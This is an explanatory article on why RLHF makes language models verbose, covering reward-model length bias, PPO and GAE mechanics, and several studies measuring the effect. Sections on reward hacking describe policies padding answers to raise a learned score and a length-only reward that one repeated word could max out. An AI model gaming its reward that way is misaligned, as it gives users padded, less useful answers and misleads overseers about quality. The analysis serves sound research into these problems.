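# Why RLHF makes language models verbose: reward-model bias and PPO implementation details

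## How RLHF works and where extra length can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers apply it to a model that can already follow instructions. Much of the tone and formatting people associate with chat assistants comes from RLHF, which also tends to make answers longer.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes answers from the same model before and after RLHF. Asked why adults don't roll off the bed, the model first answered in one 29-word sentence, saying that adults have developed the muscle memory that keeps them still in their sleep. After RLHF, it used seven sentences and about 175 words. The first sentence gives roughly the old answer. The rest add that moving in one's sleep is uncomfortable, that falling out of bed could hurt, that some people like to stay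 in one position, that certain medical conditions cause movement at night and that medication might help. The last sentence concludes that it is mostly a matter of choice and comfort, which is hard to reconcile with the first. In another pair, the longer answer was also more accurate. Asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate, the model first picked paper cups and plastic cups. After RLHF, it correctly picked iron nails and aluminum nails, then continued for well over a hundred words.

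Average answer length grew on all three datasets in the study. It rose from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230 on WebGPT, a set of long-form questions with human preference labels, from 203 to 257 on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues. Those were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, but answers still grow longer in more recent work. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens under GRPO, a later relative of the algorithm that Singhal and colleagues used.

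### From demonstrations to a reward model

RLHF starts from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects example answers and trains the model to predict each next token in them, which produces the SFT model. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose three-stage recipe became standard, used about 10,000 example answers, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

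This stage already affects answer length. Each demonstration ends with an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and the model learns to produce that token as it learns any other. No separate setting controls length. The model gives EOS some probability at every position, and the answer stops when EOS is sampled. If this probability were the same everywhere, which is unrealistic, an average answer of 100 tokens would correspond to a 1% chance of stopping at each token, and an average of 230 to a chance of about 0.43%. A small change in the probability of EOS at every position can therefore more than double the average length of an answer.

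The next step uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x and two answers, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). Human raters labeled the WebGPT pairs, but labels can also come from other sources. Upvotes decided between the Stack Exchange answers. For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the rejected one came from a prompt that asked for unhelpful output.

The reward model turns these comparisons into a score. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole answer, r(x, y). Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

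P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If both answers get the same score, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 1, the chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted theirs in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* so that human-written summaries averaged 0. Any feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones will lower the loss, even if it has little to do with quality. If the preferred answer is more often the longer one, a reward model that adds a little reward for each extra token will fit the data better than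 one that ignores length, other things equal.

### What PPO maximizes

The policy is the language model that reinforcement learning trains, and it starts as a copy of the SFT model. It generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The full reward combines the score with a charge for drifting away from the SFT model:

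R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the answer under the policy, and π_SFT(y|x) is its probability under the SFT model. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. This term is therefore called the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are most likely to be reliable.

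The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and each token gets its own KL term. The score is added only at the last token. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) logged one summary token by token in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and found this pattern, with a score of 4.50 at the EOS token and KL terms elsewhere. The table below uses that score and their β of 0.05 for a five-token answer with made-up probabilities.

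| Token | Probability, policy | Probability, SFT model | KL term | Score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.035 | | −0.035 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.035 | | +0.035 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.069 | | −0.069 |
| EOS | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.009 | 4.50 | 4.491 |
| Total | | | −0.078 | 4.50 | 4.422 |

Most reinforcement learning also uses a discount factor, which makes later rewards worth less. At 0.99 per step, a reward that comes 130 steps later loses nearly three quarters of its value. RLHF usually sets the factor to 1 because what matters is the whole answer. If a policy reaches the same score at token 230 instead of token 100, its reward is therefore not reduced, except by any KL penalty on the extra tokens.

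Each response gets only one score, at the end, so PPO has to estimate how much each of its few hundred tokens contributed. It does this with a value model, another network that predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. Huang and colleagues initialize this network with the reward model's weights. A token's advantage is how much higher the reward turned out to be than the value model predicted at that token. In an example of Lambert's, the final reward is 0.73, and the value model predicts 0.45 at the first token and 0.73 at the last, so the first token's advantage is 0.28 and the last token's is zero.

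That calculation carries the final reward all the way back to the first token, which makes for noisy estimates. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) blends it with a shorter view. It first computes the surprise at each token, meaning the reward there plus the change in the value model's prediction:

δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

It then adds up the surprises from that token onward, shrinking each by a factor λ for every step of distance:

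Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ at 1, this gives the full calculation, and with λ at 0, it covers only one token ahead. At the common setting of 0.95, a prediction error at the EOS token counts at 60% strength for a token 10 positions earlier, 8% at 50 positions, and less than 1% at 100. Any further credit for early tokens has to come through the value model's predictions at the tokens in between.

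PPO then takes the ratio ρₜ between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability when the policy generated the answer, and maximizes

min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)

With ε at 0.2, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further brings no gain until the next batch of answers. Clipping limits the size of each step but doesn't prevent many small steps in the same direction.

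None of this requires long answers. Extra length can enter through what developers supply or set: the preference data and the reward model trained on it, the size of β, any rescaling of the reward, the score for an answer that hits the length limit before an EOS token, and the value of λ. The common practice of dividing an answer's loss by its number of tokens may also add length. Lambert traces that division to how RLHF is implemented, not to the formal derivation.

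### Two explanations for the growth

Singhal and colleagues list six papers from 2020 to 2023 that noted longer outputs after RLHF, and write that this work largely dismissed the growth "as an artifact of PPO". That is slightly unfair to Stiennon and colleagues, who tried to limit the effect of length by keeping only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, and then measured the effect that remained. Length differences explained about a third of the gap in human preference between their 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model and its supervised counterpart. But they treated length mainly as a confounder in judging quality, rather than as a problem to trace to its cause in training.

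Singhal and colleagues tried to trace the extra length and named the reward model as the dominant source. Their challenge leaves two possible explanations.

The reward explanation is that the reward model scores longer answers higher than their quality warrants, so any competent optimizer, including PPO, will lengthen answers as it raises the score. If this is right, length should grow under quite different algorithms that use the same reward model, and should stop growing if that model is replaced with one that has no length bias. A longer answer is sometimes more informative, and scoring it higher for that reason is not bias.

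The strong version of the optimizer explanation is that the training algorithm's settings make answers longer even when the reward does not depend on length. The weak version is that the reward makes answers longer and the settings affect by how much. In both versions, training with the same reward model but different settings should produce answers of different lengths.

Changing either the reward or the optimizer while holding the other fixed shows how each affects length. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) did this for the optimizer in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*. They trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, under identical conditions except for the loss function. Its answers grew longer over training with GRPO but shorter with GSPO, a variant that reweights and clips whole answers instead of single tokens, so the loss function alone can determine whether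 length rises or falls. The experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rather than RLHF. The main reward came from checking the answer against a known solution, so there was no learned reward model that could be biased. The paper also has evidence that factors outside the optimizer affect length. With GSPO held fixed, adding a set of harder math problems to the training data made answers grow instead of shrink.

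The opposite test keeps PPO and changes the reward model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) ran PPO on the same 20,000 prompts against several reward models with different corrections for length bias, then compared the average length of the resulting answers. Even the least biased reward model still had a correlation of 0.468 between score and length on a standard test set, so if answers grow anyway, the remaining bias could be responsible just as easily as PPO.

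A higher β would shorten answers even if the reward model caused all of the extra length, because it keeps the policy closer to the SFT model. Finding that a higher β shortens answers therefore doesn't show that a low β caused the length. The finding supports the weak form of the optimizer explanation, but evidence for the strong form would have to show answers growing longer under a reward that doesn't depend on length.

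Some growth fits neither explanation neatly. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes length rising rapidly during RLHF, mostly in the reasoning trace, the working the model writes before its answer. The judge that supplied the reward assessed only the final answer, so it could not have rewarded long traces directly. Longer traces may have raised the reward indirectly by improving the answers, or they may have grown during optimization because the reward did not penalize length. The developers did not consider this reward hacking, but they added a length penalty to reduce redundant thinking.

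## How reward models come to favour long answers

The bias starts in the preference data, where it is small. Singhal and colleagues found that always picking the longer answer matched the preference label for 55.7% of the pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack Exchange and 63.1% in RLCD, compared with 50% for random guessing.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) also found that preferred answers were generally longer than rejected ones across 14 commonly used preference datasets. They attribute this to human raters, who tend to like detail. Raters can't explain all of it, though, because the largest of the three imbalances above is in RLCD, whose labels are synthetic. RLCD's rejected answers came from prompts requesting unhelpful output, which probably made them shorter.

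### From a slight imbalance to a strong correlation

Singhal and colleagues then measured how closely the trained reward models' scores followed answer length. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers and computed the correlation between length and score, then averaged the correlations over prompts. Some questions need long answers, and some prompts draw high scores whatever the answer, so a correlation across all answers can come from differences between prompts. Computing the correlation within each prompt rules this out.

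| Dataset | Length rule matches label | Reward model matches label | Within-prompt correlation of score and length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

WebGPT has the weakest imbalance and the strongest correlation. Its correlation of 0.72 means length accounts for roughly half of the variation in scores among answers to the same prompt. Its reward model is also the least accurate of the three, and is less than 6 percentage points more accurate than the length rule.

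Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a 55.7% tendency to prefer the longer answer can lead to a correlation of 0.72 between a reward model's scores and length. A reward model that could detect only which of two answers is longer would minimize its loss by giving the longer WebGPT answer a 55.7% chance of winning, which takes a score gap of log(0.557 / 0.443), or 0.23. That would lower the loss only from 0.693 to 0.687. The model's scores would still correlate very strongly with length, because they depend on nothing else and correlation isn't affected by how large the variation in scores is.

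So a reward model's scores can correlate strongly with length even if the model has learned only a little about length, provided it has learned even less about everything else. That would explain why the correlation is highest on WebGPT, where accuracy is lowest. It also means that how strongly the reward pushes the policy toward longer answers depends not only on the correlation but also on the size of the score differences, relative to β and after any rescaling of the reward.

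### Which pairs the reward model learns

To find out where the correlation comes from, Singhal and colleagues used dataset cartography, a 2020 technique that sorts training examples by how a model's confidence in them changes during training. They trained each reward model for five passes through the data instead of the usual one or two, to get steadier measurements. For every preference pair, they tracked the reward model's confidence, meaning the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Confidence is negative when the model ranks the pair wrongly. They averaged each pair's confidence over training, grouped pairs with similar averages into bins, and calculated how often the length rule was right in each bin.

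The reward model's confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, so it never learned to tell the two answers apart. The length rule did well on pairs with high confidence and badly on pairs with negative confidence. Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models are brittle because they fail to learn from most of the data, and that a limited set of easy examples can then have an outsized effect. The preferred answer in those examples is usually the longer one.

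The loss function makes it plausible that a reward model could learn to favour length from a small imbalance in the data. At the start of training, each pair pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the other's with about the same force. If people preferred one answer for its accuracy, another for its tone and a third for a good example, those pushes affect different features, and a small dataset may not contain enough of each kind to add up. Pushes related to length all affect the same feature. In the WebGPT data, the preferred answer is longer in 55.7% of pairs and shorter in 44.3%, which leaves a steady net push toward longer answers from about 11% of the pairs.

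The pattern in the bins confirms that the reward models rely on length, but it doesn't show that a few easy pairs are the reason. Any reward model that scores by length, whatever the cause, will be confident about pairs in which the longer answer won and wrong about pairs in which it lost.

WebGPT's confidence values are symmetric around zero and barely move during training. On Stack Exchange and RLCD, where the reward models are more accurate, the pairs whose confidence does move tend to end up with the correct preference. When Singhal and colleagues removed the easy examples from RLCD, its plot looked more like WebGPT's, which fits their view that reward models rely on length when they can't learn much else. In the most direct test, retraining on only a middle portion of the pairs, ranked by confidence, cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack Exchange but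 only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. The small drop on WebGPT means easy pairs can't be the main source of the correlation there.

A larger reward model might learn more from the same preference pairs and rely less on length. Singhal and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one, and accuracy improved only marginally, which they take as a sign that scale is not the main bottleneck. The test is limited because they compared the models' accuracy but not their correlation with length, and because the two sizes are close by the standards of later models.

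Their experiment with harmlessness preferences is more informative. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons, in which the better answer is the one less likely to do harm. It matched 68% of held-out labels, about the same accuracy as the Stack Exchange model, but its scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of around −0.3. Short answers are often safe, and refusals are usually both short and safe. When the researchers ran PPO against this reward model alone, answers had not grown longer by the time training converged, although they eventually began to look strange.

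PPO didn't lengthen answers here, which counts against the strong version of the optimizer explanation, according to which PPO lengthens answers even if the reward doesn't depend on length. The result isn't conclusive, because a correlation of −0.3 favours shorter answers and could have hidden a mild tendency of PPO to lengthen them. A reward with a correlation of zero would be a cleaner test. Still, any such tendency must have been weak enough for a modest preference for short answers to cancel it. The experiment also shows that poor accuracy doesn't by itself produce a preference for long answers, since the direction of the bias depends on the preference data.

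### Whether rewarding length is a mistake

Many researchers treat a reward model's preference for length as an error. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) described it as a shortcut based on the false assumption that people prefer longer answers, and noted that longer answers need not be more helpful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, presents the exploitation of style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that raters struggle to evaluate complex answers and take length as a sign of thoroughness. They argue that this association survives when training compresses everything people value into a single score, because length is easier to represent than conciseness or relevance.

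Hu and colleagues think this is too simple. They divide the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers things like correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which is the amount of information in the answer and usually grows with length:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Judges who prefer longer answers may mostly be responding to the extra information. In one test of this idea, GPT-4 answered the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models, both in its ordinary way and under various special instructions, and also served as the judge. Answers repeated three times lost to the originals, and answers padded with broad, unrelated detail lost too. Answers written to be detailed beat the ordinary ones, which beat answers written to be concise.

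The judge's preference for longer answers also had a limit. Against ordinary GPT-4 answers, which averaged 364 words, answers averaging 146 words won 21% of the time. The win rate rose to 63% at 541 words and 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913 words, which suggests that the judge wasn't simply counting words.

These tests rule out only the crudest form of length bias. GPT-4 is a capable judge that can easily detect repetition, but a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons may miss it. Hu and colleagues also use a generous measure of information, an entropy calculated from the text. Even by that measure, the gain was fairly small, about 26% between the 146-word answers and the 913-word answers, which were six times as long.

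They also asked 25 people who work with language models to compare the answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that each type of GPT-4 answer won, first against the ordinary answers and then against GPT-4 answers of similar length.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human win rate against ordinary answers | Human win rate against answers of similar length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
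| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |

People clearly prefer longer answers, at least in this setting. Matching the lengths removes about half of the detailed answers' lead over 50% and about half of the concise answers' deficit. It is disputed whether the half that disappears reflects a preference for the information that fits into a longer answer or for length itself, since matching lengths removes both.

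Hu and colleagues also ran ten common reward models on the concise, ordinary and detailed answers. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. Their human judges ranked the three types in the same order, so this result isn't evidence of an error, though the researchers present it as evidence of length bias. Showing an error would require a case where the reward models' rankings differ from people's, or one where length changes and the content doesn't.

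Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, tried to isolate the effect of length on the score. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers doesn't do this, because long answers may also be more careful or better formatted. It is better to have a language model rewrite a long answer as a short one and compare the two scores, but the rewriter changes other things as well. In one test, they asked GPT-4o to change only whether a typo-filled movie review began with a vowel. It also corrected the typos, which raised the score from −7.6 to −5.6. Taken at face value, that comparison implies that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

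Their solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite the review a second time, so that it begins with a vowel again, and to compare the two rewrites. Neither contains typos and both score −5.6, so the false effect disappears. For length, the procedure turns a long answer into a short one and then back into a long one. Across several of the leading reward models of the time, the naive estimate of length's effect was much larger than the estimate from double rewriting. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation.

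Singhal's correlations are naive in this sense. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes differences between prompts, but the longest of eight answers may also be the most informative. This matters more for judging whether the reward model is making a mistake than for predicting whether PPO will lengthen answers. If the policy's longer answers score better, PPO will favour them even if the reward model is responding to something that merely comes with length. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show how a policy trained on the reward would behave.

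Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues combined double rewriting with human judgments in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). To test length, they used GPT-4o to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in verbosity, based on 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Three people judged each pair. The researchers also gave the pairs to four reward models and to three commercial language models acting as judges. The wordier version won 60.1% of the time, and the reward models' choices often conflicted with those of the human majority.

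Across length and four other features (list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness), the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can amplify slight patterns in their training data into preferences that people don't share. This is the best evidence here that rewarding length is partly a mistake, but it's modest evidence about length in particular. A 60% preference is not far above even, and people's dislike of jargon and vagueness may account for much of the −0.12 average. The wordier answers also added some content. In the example they print, a 10-word sentence about the benefits of exercise grows to 41 words, some of which suggest cycling or jogging for at least 30 minutes a day.

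The two views can be reconciled. People do value the information in longer answers, and a reward model that learns this from comparisons has learned something true. But it has learned it from answers in which length and information went together. Once a policy starts adding whatever raises the score, it can add text that isn't informative. The longer answer about rolling off the bed, for instance, gained both information and a contradiction.

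### Newer reward models and the penalty for verbosity

The evidence so far comes mostly from reward models of 2023 and 2024. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Four were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard reward-model benchmark, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model. They used grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset because a correct solution stays correct however long it is.

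Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tried each problem 100 times, and one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words) were kept. The same model was then asked to rewrite the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with the same answer. These verbose versions averaged 477 words. The test measures how often a reward model scores the correct solution above the incorrect one. A reward model that ignores length should do equally well with the concise and verbose versions.

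| Reward model | Correct solution wins, concise | Correct solution wins, verbose | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The DeBERTa model shows an extreme form of the classic bias toward long answers. It does no better than chance when the two solutions are about equally long, but picks the correct one 84% of the time when that solution is much longer. The four newer models are biased against long answers. They usually pick the correct solution, but their accuracy falls by 7 to 25 percentage points when that solution is made verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think that this overcorrected.

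That reading is probably right in outline, but the verbose solution was rewritten and the incorrect one wasn't, a weakness that double rewriting is meant to fix. If the rewriter introduced clumsy phrasing or small mistakes, a good reward model would give the verbose solution a lower score for reasons other than length. A 477-word solution to a simple sum is also worse than a short one, so some penalty is reasonable, but a penalty large enough to rank a wrong answer above a right one is harder to defend.

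Fein and colleagues also found that a simple correction removes most of the difference. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its final internal representation h, and computes the score from that. They averaged h over the verbose correct solutions and over the concise ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p along which verbose and concise solutions differ. Before scoring a new answer, they remove the part of h that lies along p:

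h′ = h − (p · h) p

In two dimensions, if p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10), then p · h = 11 and h′ = h − 11p = (−1.6, 1.2). This removes the component of h along p, so the score can't depend on that component.

After the correction, AllenAI-Llama-8B picked the verbose correct solution 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and picked the concise one about as often as before. The gap also shrank for the three Skywork models, though only slightly for Skywork-Llama-8B. DeBERTa fell from 83.7% to 46.6% on verbose solutions, which confirms that its apparent skill had come from length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Removing one direction had a large effect, which suggests that these models represent length in a fairly simple way. In the smallest Skywork model, however, a classifier could still partly separate verbose from concise solutions after the researchers had removed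 that direction.

It would be wrong to conclude that newer reward models dislike length in general. Over all the answers in RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between length and score was positive for every model, at 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. That figure pools answers to different prompts, though, and so mixes in the differences between prompts that Singhal and colleagues took care to exclude. Fein and colleagues also measured correlations within prompts, using 64 answers to each from a small Llama model:

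| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | +0.03 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | +0.02 |

These values are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 of 2023. Part of the drop may come from the choice of prompts and answers, since even DeBERTa, which clearly favours long solutions, reaches only 0.17 on the AlpacaEval prompts. But the newer models are close to zero on both sets, and they give padded answers lower scores on GSM8K. Together with the positive pooled correlations, these results roughly fit reward models that give credit for the content of a long answer and little or no credit for the length itself. Hu and colleagues think a good judge should behave in much the same way, except in the cases where a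 correct answer loses because it is verbose.

The claim that reward models score long answers too highly therefore needs to specify the models' date and training data. It fits DeBERTa and the models that Singhal and colleagues trained on uncurated preference pairs, but it describes the newer four models poorly. Developers have to measure the length bias of the reward model used in each training run, preferably on several answers to the same prompt from the policy they intend to train.

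Running PPO with AllenAI-Llama-8B, a reward model whose scores fall slightly with length on chat prompts, would help test whether reward-model bias makes answers longer. If answers still became much longer, a bias toward length in the reward would be an unlikely cause. Fein and colleagues did not train any policies, so their results don't include this test.

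## How much of the reward gain is length

If a reward model favours long answers, PPO can raise the score by making answers longer, but most of the gain could still come from other changes. Singhal and colleagues estimated each share by comparing answers of similar length from before and after training. They grouped answers from the SFT model and the trained policy into length buckets 20 tokens wide, then subtracted the SFT model's average reward from the policy's in each bucket. The non-length reward gain (NRG) is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers from both models in each bucket. Dividing NRG by ΔR, the overall rise in average reward, gives the share of the gain that doesn't come from shifting to longer answers.

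The following example is invented and has 100 answers from each model.

| Length | SFT answers | SFT average reward | Policy answers | Policy average reward | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80–99 tokens | 60 | 0.0 | 10 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| 100–119 tokens | 30 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 120–139 tokens | 10 | 1.0 | 60 | 1.0 | 0 |

The average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.80, so ΔR is 0.55. NRG is (70 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.1 + 70 × 0) / 200 = 0.10, or 18% of the gain. The other 0.45 comes from moving answers from the short, low-scoring bucket to the long, high-scoring one.

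The result depends on the weights. Counting only the SFT model's answers would give an NRG of 0.15 (27% of the gain), and counting only the policy's would give 0.05 (9%). The first figure is higher because PPO in this example improved short answers most, and the trained policy produces few of them.

Singhal and colleagues ran PPO at their standard β of 0.04 and again at 0.12.

| Dataset | ΔR, β = 0.04 | NRG, β = 0.04 | NRG share, β = 0.04 | NRG share, β = 0.12 |
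| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain comes from length. The non-length share is larger at high β because ΔR fell from 0.82 to 0.20 while NRG barely moved, from 0.02 to 0.03. The policy lengthened its answers less and gained less reward. The larger share therefore doesn't mean that PPO found something better to optimize. Small differences between these shares are weak evidence, since average rewards given elsewhere in the paper imply a WebGPT gain of 0.70 instead of 0.82.

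Much less of the reward gain on Stack Exchange appears to come from length, but its answers had little room to grow. They already averaged 203 tokens before PPO, and sampling stopped at 256. Singhal and colleagues give this as the likely reason, and add that reward on technical questions may depend more on features other than length.

### When the lengths barely overlap

The calculation needs answers from both models in the same bucket, and WebGPT and Stack Exchange have few such buckets. On WebGPT, for example, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. If a bucket holds three unusually long SFT answers and a hundred policy answers, the difference depends heavily on those three.

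Singhal and colleagues added the high-β runs for this reason. On WebGPT, the high-β answers averaged 120 tokens, so 15.1% is a better estimate than 2.0% of the share of the gain that doesn't come from length. About 85% of the gain still comes from length. The high-β runs don't help on Stack Exchange, where the answers still averaged 250 tokens.

Statisticians call the missing condition positivity. To estimate the effect of a treatment, you need some treated and some untreated cases at every value of the other variables. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises the same problem for AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates, which are calculated without checking whether the condition holds. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the data-curation company DatologyAI compared vision-language models at matched lengths. For one pair, the length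 distributions overlapped by only 2.2%, and the company concluded that it couldn't match them.

Even where lengths overlap, the SFT and policy answers in a bucket mostly respond to different prompts, so differences between prompts affect the comparison, as they do in a correlation pooled across prompts. A 180-token SFT answer probably comes from a question that needs a long explanation, while a 180-token policy answer may come from an ordinary question. This mismatch could raise or lower NRG.

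### Training on length alone

If most of the reward gain is length, PPO might do about as well without a reward model. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the score with a formula:

R*(y) = 1 − |len(y) / L − 1|

L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD. With L at 156, an answer of 100 tokens earns a reward of 0.64, one of 156 tokens earns 1 and one of 230 tokens earns 0.53. This reward depends only on length, so one word repeated to the target length would earn the maximum. The usual KL penalty still applied.

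They compared this length-only PPO with two other ways of getting longer answers. The first was the same PPO without the KL penalty. The second used no reinforcement learning and kept the longest of eight answers sampled from the SFT model. AlpacaFarm, which simulates human raters with 12 differently configured annotators built on OpenAI models, judged 500 answers per dataset against the SFT model's. The table shows average length and win rate against the SFT model.

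| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Ordinary PPO | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| Length-only PPO | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

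Length-only PPO did about as well as PPO with a learned reward model. With 500 comparisons, a win rate has a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points, so the gaps of 1 or 2 points between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

In direct comparisons with ordinary PPO, length-only PPO won 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD, but only 43% on Stack Exchange, a statistically significant loss. The learned reward did contribute something on Stack Exchange, which had by far the highest NRG share of the datasets. The two methods had almost the same win rate against the SFT model there, which shows that comparing methods only through a common opponent can hide a real difference between them.

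The judge may simply be biased toward long answers, in which case any method that adds length will appear to help. That could fully explain the Stack Exchange results, where all four methods produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57% to 59% of the time.

Length can't be the whole explanation on the other two datasets. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while length-only PPO's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, removing the KL penalty raised the average length from 98 to 163 tokens and lowered the win rate from 64% to 51%. A judge that mainly favored length would have preferred the longer answers in both cases. So length-only PPO must have improved the answers in some other way that the judge preferred, even though its reward didn't measure quality.

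Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive or broken text is improbable under the SFT model, so it incurs a large penalty. The policy can reach the target length with a smaller penalty by writing more of what the SFT model would plausibly write, such as further description. The poor results without the penalty fit this explanation, but it doesn't account for why the longest of eight samples did badly, since those samples come straight from the SFT model. Picking the longest sample may favor answers that wandered off the subject. PPO may also have made the policy's sampling less random, which could improve answers whatever the reward. The paper tests neither possibility.

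### Length bias in automatic judges

Judges can still inflate the gains, by an amount that varies between judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five language models 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call these ties. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version, at −0.12. When the shorter answer was a truncated version instead, all five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

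A larger test seems to contradict this. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary answer pairs with expert labels, and correlated the difference in length with the verdict. Every correlation was below 0.011. Llama 3.3 70B, the most length-biased judge in Soumik's test, had a correlation of 0.001.

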